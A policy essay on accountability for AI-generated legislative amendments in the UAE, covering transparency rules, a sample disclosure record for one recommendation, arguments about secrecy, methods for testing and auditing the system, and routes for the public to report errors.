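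The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for describing a tool, including its purpose, data and risks, and who is responsible for it. Central government departments must publish a completed record for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. Government policy, rather than statute, imposes this requirement, and there are exemptions. The requirement would probably cover a system that recommends amendments but might not cover one that corrects cross-references.

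The British records describe each AI tool as a whole rather than its individual outputs. A reader could learn that a ministry uses AI to analyse tenancy law, but not that the AI proposed the 14-day limit. The standard is a useful start, but it would not let anyone reconstruct a particular recommendation.

The Inter-Parliamentary Union, the international organisation of national parliaments, published guidelines on AI in 2024, covering risks, human oversight, transparency and training. These guidelines come closest to addressing legislative work, but they are voluntary and meant for parliaments, whereas the UAE's system belongs to the Cabinet's staff. The Federal National Council could still use them as a basis for asking the government what part AI played in each bill.

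### What binds the UAE

The UAE has no general AI law. Its 2024 AI charter has 12 principles, including transparency, human oversight and accountability, but it is not binding, according to Latham & Watkins. A resident who wants to know whether AI proposed a fine can't sue on the basis of the charter alone. The country's personal data law is binding, but it exempts government data and public authorities that process personal data, so it offers little protection against the Cabinet's own system.

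In June 2026, Sheikh Mohammed approved an Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority. Its tasks include proposing legislation, setting AI standards and ensuring that federal bodies comply, according to Zawya's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority*. The authority could in principle require a public record for each AI recommendation. But an analysis on the legal site Mondaq found that the government had not yet published the legal instruments the authority would use or said whether the authority could enforce its standards.

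Even with full powers, the authority would be in an awkward position to supervise the lawmaking system, because it reports to the Cabinet, whose staff run that system. Its chairman, Omar Al Olama, is also the minister of state for AI, and the authority has to promote government AI as well as set limits on it.

The agentic AI programme has more force inside the government. In April 2026, Sheikh Mohammed announced that ministers and heads of federal bodies would be assessed partly on how quickly they adopt agentic AI, according to WAM's *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026). The announcement describes the goal as AI for "autonomous execution and decision-making". The Cabinet later adopted a framework that puts each minister in charge of their ministry's AI team (Zawya's *UAE to use Agentic AI in 50% of government operations*).

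On 25 November 2026, the Cabinet approved a strategy for the programme, which aims to at least halve the time government operations take and improve the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90 percent. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) gives no baseline for the 90 percent. These decisions work as instructions to ministries, but none of the announcements gives residents a right to see or challenge an AI recommendation.

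Ministers therefore have a stronger incentive to adopt AI than to question it. A minister who sends half of the system's recommendations back for further checks may be doing the job well but look like a slow adopter. The assessment could also count the serious errors each ministry finds before a law takes effect, which would reward ministers for careful review.

The government has already promised much of what a binding rule would require. According to the UAE Cabinet's website, Al Hammadi said in Davos that the system would work within clear legal procedures and support transparency and due process. A Cabinet decision requiring the office to keep and publish records would turn this promise into a binding rule, and auditors could check whether the office followed it.

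### A record for one recommendation

A label such as "prepared with AI" would tell the public very little. If officials use AI for nearly every bill, nearly every bill will have the label, whether the software corrected a comma or proposed a new crime. A record of each recommendation is more useful. For the cut from 30 to 14 days, it could look like this, with invented details:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
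| Recommendation | Shorten the period in Article 14 from 30 to 14 days; issued on 3 June 2024 |
| Sources and versions | Articles 14 and 41 as in force on 1 June 2024; 46 rulings, each linked to the version the court applied |
| Known gaps | No data on disputes that tenants and landlords settled privately |
| Model and instructions | Name and version of the model; full instructions attached; 17 of 20 runs recommended 14 days and three recommended 7 |
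| Evidence of effects | Forecast from 4,000 tenancies: average wait falls from 24 to 12 days, disputes rise from 20 to 30 per 1,000 |
| Weight | One extra dispute per 1,000 tenancies counts as much as 0.5 days of waiting; chosen by the ministry |
| Rejected alternatives | 7 days, because of more disputes; keeping 30 days and telling tenants how to complain, because few tenants responded to an earlier campaign |
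| Reviewers' changes | Fine in Article 41 now refers to "the period in Article 14"; period starts when the tenant hands over the keys; new limit covers only tenants who move out from 1 January 2025 |
| Approval | Names of the head of the office and the minister, with dates and the minister's reasons |
| Later check | Compare actual waits and disputes with the forecast in January 2026 |

A tenants' group could use this record to argue that the ministry gave too much weight to disputes, since a weight of 0.3 would have led to a limit of seven days. A landlord could question the forecast. Investigators would see that the system had left Article 41 unchanged and that a person corrected the mistake, so they could check for the same mistake in other amendments.

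The software should copy the sources, versions, instructions and number of runs from its logs, because a model that writes them from memory may invent some. People should write the entries on reviewers' changes and the minister's reasons. If writing these takes half an hour for a recommendation that needs four hours of review, it adds about 12.5 percent to the work. The record for a recommendation that only corrects a cross-reference would need just a few lines.

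### The case for secrecy

Security is a good reason to delay publishing some records. If the system finds a gap in customs law, smugglers could learn about it from the record and use it before the law is amended. The office can publish the record once the amendment takes effect. Some records on defence or policing may have to stay secret for longer. But using the same software for defence work is not a reason to withhold a record on rental deposits.

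Officials also need to give ministers candid advice. A lawyer may write fewer objections if newspapers could publish them the next day. British and American freedom of information laws protect some internal advice partly for this reason. The concern is strongest for notes by junior staff and weak for the model's output, because a model has no career to protect. The office could publish the reviewers' changes but name only the head of the office and the minister.

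Whether to publish the instructions officials gave the AI is harder to decide, because they can reveal what the officials wanted. "Find the best period for returning deposits" is harmless, but "Find arguments for 14 days" would be embarrassing. This is also the best reason to publish them, because a reader who sees the second instruction will know that arguments against 14 days may be missing.

The record doesn't need the model's inner workings or its training data, which vendors may reasonably protect as trade secrets. The vendor's standing instructions are the difficult case because they can shape every recommendation. A vendor could reasonably keep some of them from competitors, but not from the government or its auditors. On 25 November the UAE Cabinet also approved a new section on AI procurement in the federal government's financial policies, which would be a convenient place to require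 this access. If the government leaves access out of its contracts, it will have little power to demand it after a mistake.

Disclosure can also have drawbacks. Some people will reject a good amendment simply because AI proposed it, which is perhaps why the councillor in Porto Alegre mentioned ChatGPT only after the vote. Officials might also avoid the paperwork by using a chatbot privately and presenting the result as their own. The office can reduce this temptation by keeping the record short for minor changes and having the software fill in most of it.

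On balance, the case for publishing records after most laws are enacted seems strong. Before enactment, the Federal National Council should at least get the record confidentially, since it can't properly debate an estimate it has never seen.

### Testing before and during use

The office can begin by testing the system on laws whose mistakes people have already found. Suppose the government corrected 200 drafting errors in federal laws between 2021 and 2025. The office gives the system the laws as they stood on 1 January 2021 and counts how many of the 200 errors the system flags. If it flags 150, its recall on these errors is 75 percent. As with STARA, its recall on all errors is probably lower.

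The model may have seen the corrected laws during training, so the test should focus on corrections the government made after the training data ends. It should also include amendments that failed, such as those the government soon reversed. If the system recommends many of these, it may be good at finding text that looks wrong but poor at judging whether a change will help.

The next test is to have two groups of drafters work in parallel, one with the system and one without. The office would assign amendments to them at random, and experienced lawyers would grade the results without knowing which group wrote them. Suppose that 20 percent of the ordinary drafts and 10 percent of the AI-assisted drafts contain a serious error. With 50 drafts in each group, the standard error of the difference is

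√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 50 + 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.07

or about 7 percentage points. A gap of 10 points could then easily be due to chance. With 200 drafts in each group, the standard error falls to about 3.5 points, and the same gap would be quite convincing. A short pilot with a few dozen amendments can therefore reveal glaring problems but can't show that the system is safer than ordinary drafting.

Once the system is in use, the office can publish how many errors people find in approved recommendations, separately for each type. This figure can mislead, because an office that looks less carefully will report fewer errors. Two independent teams can estimate how many errors both of them missed. Suppose that the office's own lawyers find 40 errors in a year's recommendations, outside auditors find 30 in the same set, and 20 of these are the same. The auditors found half of the errors that the lawyers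 found. If they also found half of all errors, the total is

40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

The two teams together found 50 different errors (40 + 30 − 20) out of an estimated 60 (40 × 30 ÷ 20), so about ten remain. The number remaining is probably higher, because the method assumes that all errors are equally easy to find, and both teams are likely to miss the hardest ones.

The auditors should choose which recommendations to audit, because the office may submit its best work without meaning to deceive anyone. The auditors should also have access to rejected recommendations, the vendor's instructions and the staff.

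### Comments, corrections and expiry

Members of the public will notice different errors than auditors do, because they know how a rule works in practice. A letting agent, for example, may see at once that nobody can inspect a large villa within the period allowed. If the office publishes the disclosure record with the draft, people can comment on the evidence and the rejected alternatives as well as the wording. An urgent decree-law leaves no time for this beforehand, but the government could invite comments afterwards and promise to answer them by a set date.

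People also need a way to report errors after a law takes effect. Dubai has an online platform where individuals can submit proposals about legislation and comment on drafts, according to Al Bayan. The federal government could add a link for reporting errors next to each provision, with a named office that has to reply within, say, 30 days. For the doubled fine, the government should correct the text, refund the landlords who overpaid, and check every other recommendation that used the same links. A database that collects fines automatically should make the refunds fairly easy, because it holds a list of everyone who paid.

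An expiry date forces the government to review a law. The doubled fine could revert to the old one after three years unless lawmakers renew it. Those who want to keep the change must then justify it, which is useful if it rested mainly on a forecast. But expiry dates create uncertainty, and a useful rule can lapse because nobody renewed it in time. They also fail if officials renew everything automatically, which an AI system that writes persuasive renewal papers would make easier. Expiry dates therefore suit fines and deadlines that depend on uncertain predictions better than basic rules on property or contracts, where people need to plan for decades.

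Some of these checks need little more than competent staff, while others depend on people who can contradict the Cabinet:

| Check | Can the office do it alone? | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Test on past amendments | Yes | Someone who can publish a bad result |
| Trial beside ordinary drafting | Mostly | Graders with no stake in the project |
| Published error rates | Partly | Researchers or journalists who can recount the errors |
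| Outside audit | No | An auditor whom the Cabinet can't dismiss |
| Public comment | Partly | People who can criticise safely, and a press that reports what they say |
| Route to report errors | Mostly | Independent courts, if the office refuses to correct a mistake |
| Expiry dates | Partly | A legislature that can refuse to renew the law |

The UAE is weakest on the checks that depend on people other than its rulers. The Federal National Council can't block a renewal that the rulers want. The invented references in the South African, Australian and Canadian documents came to light because journalists and academics could criticise their governments openly. In the UAE, a federal law against rumours and cybercrime may discourage people from publicly claiming that a law rests on false evidence, even if they are right.

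The government could make up for part of this without changing its constitution. It could hire a foreign university to test the system, under a contract signed beforehand that lets the university publish the results whatever they are. It could also let law firms and the financial free zones' courts report errors to the same public list. The Cabinet would still decide what to correct, but errors would be harder to ignore if anyone could look them up.
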